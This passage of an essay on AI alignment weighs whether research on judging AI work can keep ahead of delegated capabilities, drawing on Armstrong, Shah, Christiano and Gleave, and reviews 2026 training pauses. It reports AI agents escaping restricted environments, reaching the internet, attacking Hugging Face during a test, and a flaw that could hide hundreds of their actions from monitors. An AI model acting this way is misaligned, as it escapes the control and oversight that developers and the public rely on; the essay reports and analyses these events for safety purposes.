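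On that reading, the premise is much more plausible. The reward models in the weak-to-strong experiments recovered little of the available performance gap, and most of the loss on new collections remained even with correct labels. But "later" is a forecast, and such experiments can't show how long a better method will take.

Some theoretical arguments suggest that an AI system's goals will lag behind its capabilities. In an interview with AXRP, Armstrong discusses Soares's suggestion that at some point extending a system's capabilities to new situations may become much easier than extending its goals. If the system's model of the world improves while its goals keep their original definitions, the results could be terrible. This fits Armstrong's view that a system can drop a concept that no longer helps it predict events, as scientists dropped vitalism (the idea that living things contain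 a special life force), but has to keep the concepts its values depend on.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people can now convey to a computer what they mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. This advance makes crude misunderstandings like the one in the King Midas story less likely. But a system that understands that residents don't want to be poisoned still has to recognize the hidden poison as poison, and act on this when its overseers see nothing wrong.

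### Can AI speed up safety research too?

AI could help people catch up if it accelerates research on judging AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI ran the tests and repaired the weaknesses within an eleven-day pause in training.

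This is useful safety work, but anybody can check whether an agent has reached the internet. Anthropic has tried something more ambitious with agents it calls automated alignment researchers, which work on alignment itself. Such agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a score, such as how much of the performance gap a student model recovers when trained on a weak supervisor's labels. A high score wouldn't show that the method works on cases where the right answers aren't known. If the agents propose a new way to extend the concept of harm, people will have to judge that proposal too, which may be harder than judging an additive.

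The benefit also depends on what else AI speeds up. In the simple model, speeding up safety research only as much as everything else makes matters worse. If AI makes both kinds of progress twice as fast, delegated difficulty doubles every 2 months and judgeable difficulty every 6, and the lead disappears in 9 months instead of 18. If delegated difficulty continued to double every 4 months, research on judgement would have to go three times as fast to preserve the lead.

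Shah proposed handing the problem over to AI systems in stages. He guessed that systems about ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people can understand, and that people could then rely on those systems to align much stronger ones. This would extend what people can judge before they have to judge the stronger systems, provided that they can tell whether the first systems are trustworthy.

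### Developers have paused, briefly

In 2026 the two leading developers both interrupted their own work, which made the premise that nobody can slow down look weaker. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed a similar pause of several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the trigger was unauthorised action on the internet by agents in testing environments. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

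OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after the security tests described above. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, however, that METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

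One flaw that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Brotli's developers had already fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version, so most users had no protection for months. A dependable way to extend the concept of harm could also leave people unprotected if companies were slow to adopt it.

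Anthropic's latest delay is still in force. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to safety concerns, but Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that it could be extended in January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and suspended public releases of new frontier models.

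Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help create its successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, as we would expect from the premise about what developers lose by refusing. If a company trained a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15% at most, while a 90-day wait could almost double it.

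These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop when something goes wrong, and Anthropic's most recent delay suggests that they may sometimes stop beforehand. But the earlier pauses followed actions that people could easily recognise as violations, so they did not test whether a company would stop because nobody could judge its system's work. They also interrupted the development of new models, while customers could go on relying more heavily on existing ones.

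In the simple model, a pause adds one and a half times its length to the time before delegated work outgrows people's ability to judge it, because that ability keeps improving while delegated work stays the same. An eleven-day pause would add about 16 days, and a six-week pause nine weeks. This assumes that everyone pauses at once and that research on judgement continues, neither of which is guaranteed when one company acts alone.

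### Should research on extending values come early or late?

If the lead might disappear within a few years, it matters when people start working on methods that could replace it. Armstrong wants to research value generalisation early. He expects it to make AI systems more capable, and he would rather that happen while models are weak enough to control. He also thinks value generalisation will be easier to build into systems from the start than to add afterwards. If developers wait, a breakthrough could suddenly give new abilities to systems that are already powerful, or it could come after people needed it.

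Armstrong believes that strong generalisation is uniquely human and that language models will probably never develop it. If he is right, the case for starting early is less straightforward, because his own research might give AI systems a dangerous new ability, which is an argument for waiting. If he is wrong, AI systems will acquire the ability anyway, so his research adds less danger and becomes more urgent, as he acknowledges. Even if he is right, people can become dependent on systems that generalise badly, which is a reason to start early.

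Gleave's point about better tools is a reason to wait. Researchers in 2019 could not have tested ideas about human concepts on today's language models, and Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to work on safety once the problems were closer. But some work takes years no matter how many people join. If a method needs five years of development and the lead lasts three, researchers who wait until the lead is visibly shrinking will start too late.

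In 2018, Christiano argued that early research is also worthwhile because, even if it fails, it can show that the problem is hard. If only a drastic policy response would work, people should want to know that as soon as possible, because they will need time to agree on one. He thought people's behaviour would affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but that increasing research by 10% would be very cheap, while changing behaviour by a similar amount would be a huge undertaking.

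Learning whether Armstrong's approach works could still take a long time. He holds that alignment can't be divided into simpler problems without some form of generalisation, and admits that treating all of it as one problem is a judgement call. He proposes trying it to see whether it succeeds quickly or turns out to be several unrelated problems. *Value generalisation 2* adds that people can describe in advance the known ways generalisation goes wrong and require a good method to avoid them, but this doesn't cover failures that nobody has thought to describe.

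Public benchmarks could also give a false impression of progress. In a well-known example, an image classifier labelled pictures with light-coloured backgrounds as wolves, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow. Armstrong's group built a similar test with tanks photographed on cloudy days, and their algorithm separated darkness from tanks. But Armstrong points out that a large modern model could probably pass both tests without needing to generalise, because it has seen enough pictures of wolves, dogs and tanks. Its score would be weak evidence of how it would handle something new.

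The first part of his programme, recognising when a situation is new in a way that matters, could be valuable even if the rest failed, but mainly if it came early. Any study prompted by a warning of this kind would still take fifteen years, so the warning would help the water company far more now than after the company had come to depend on the additive.
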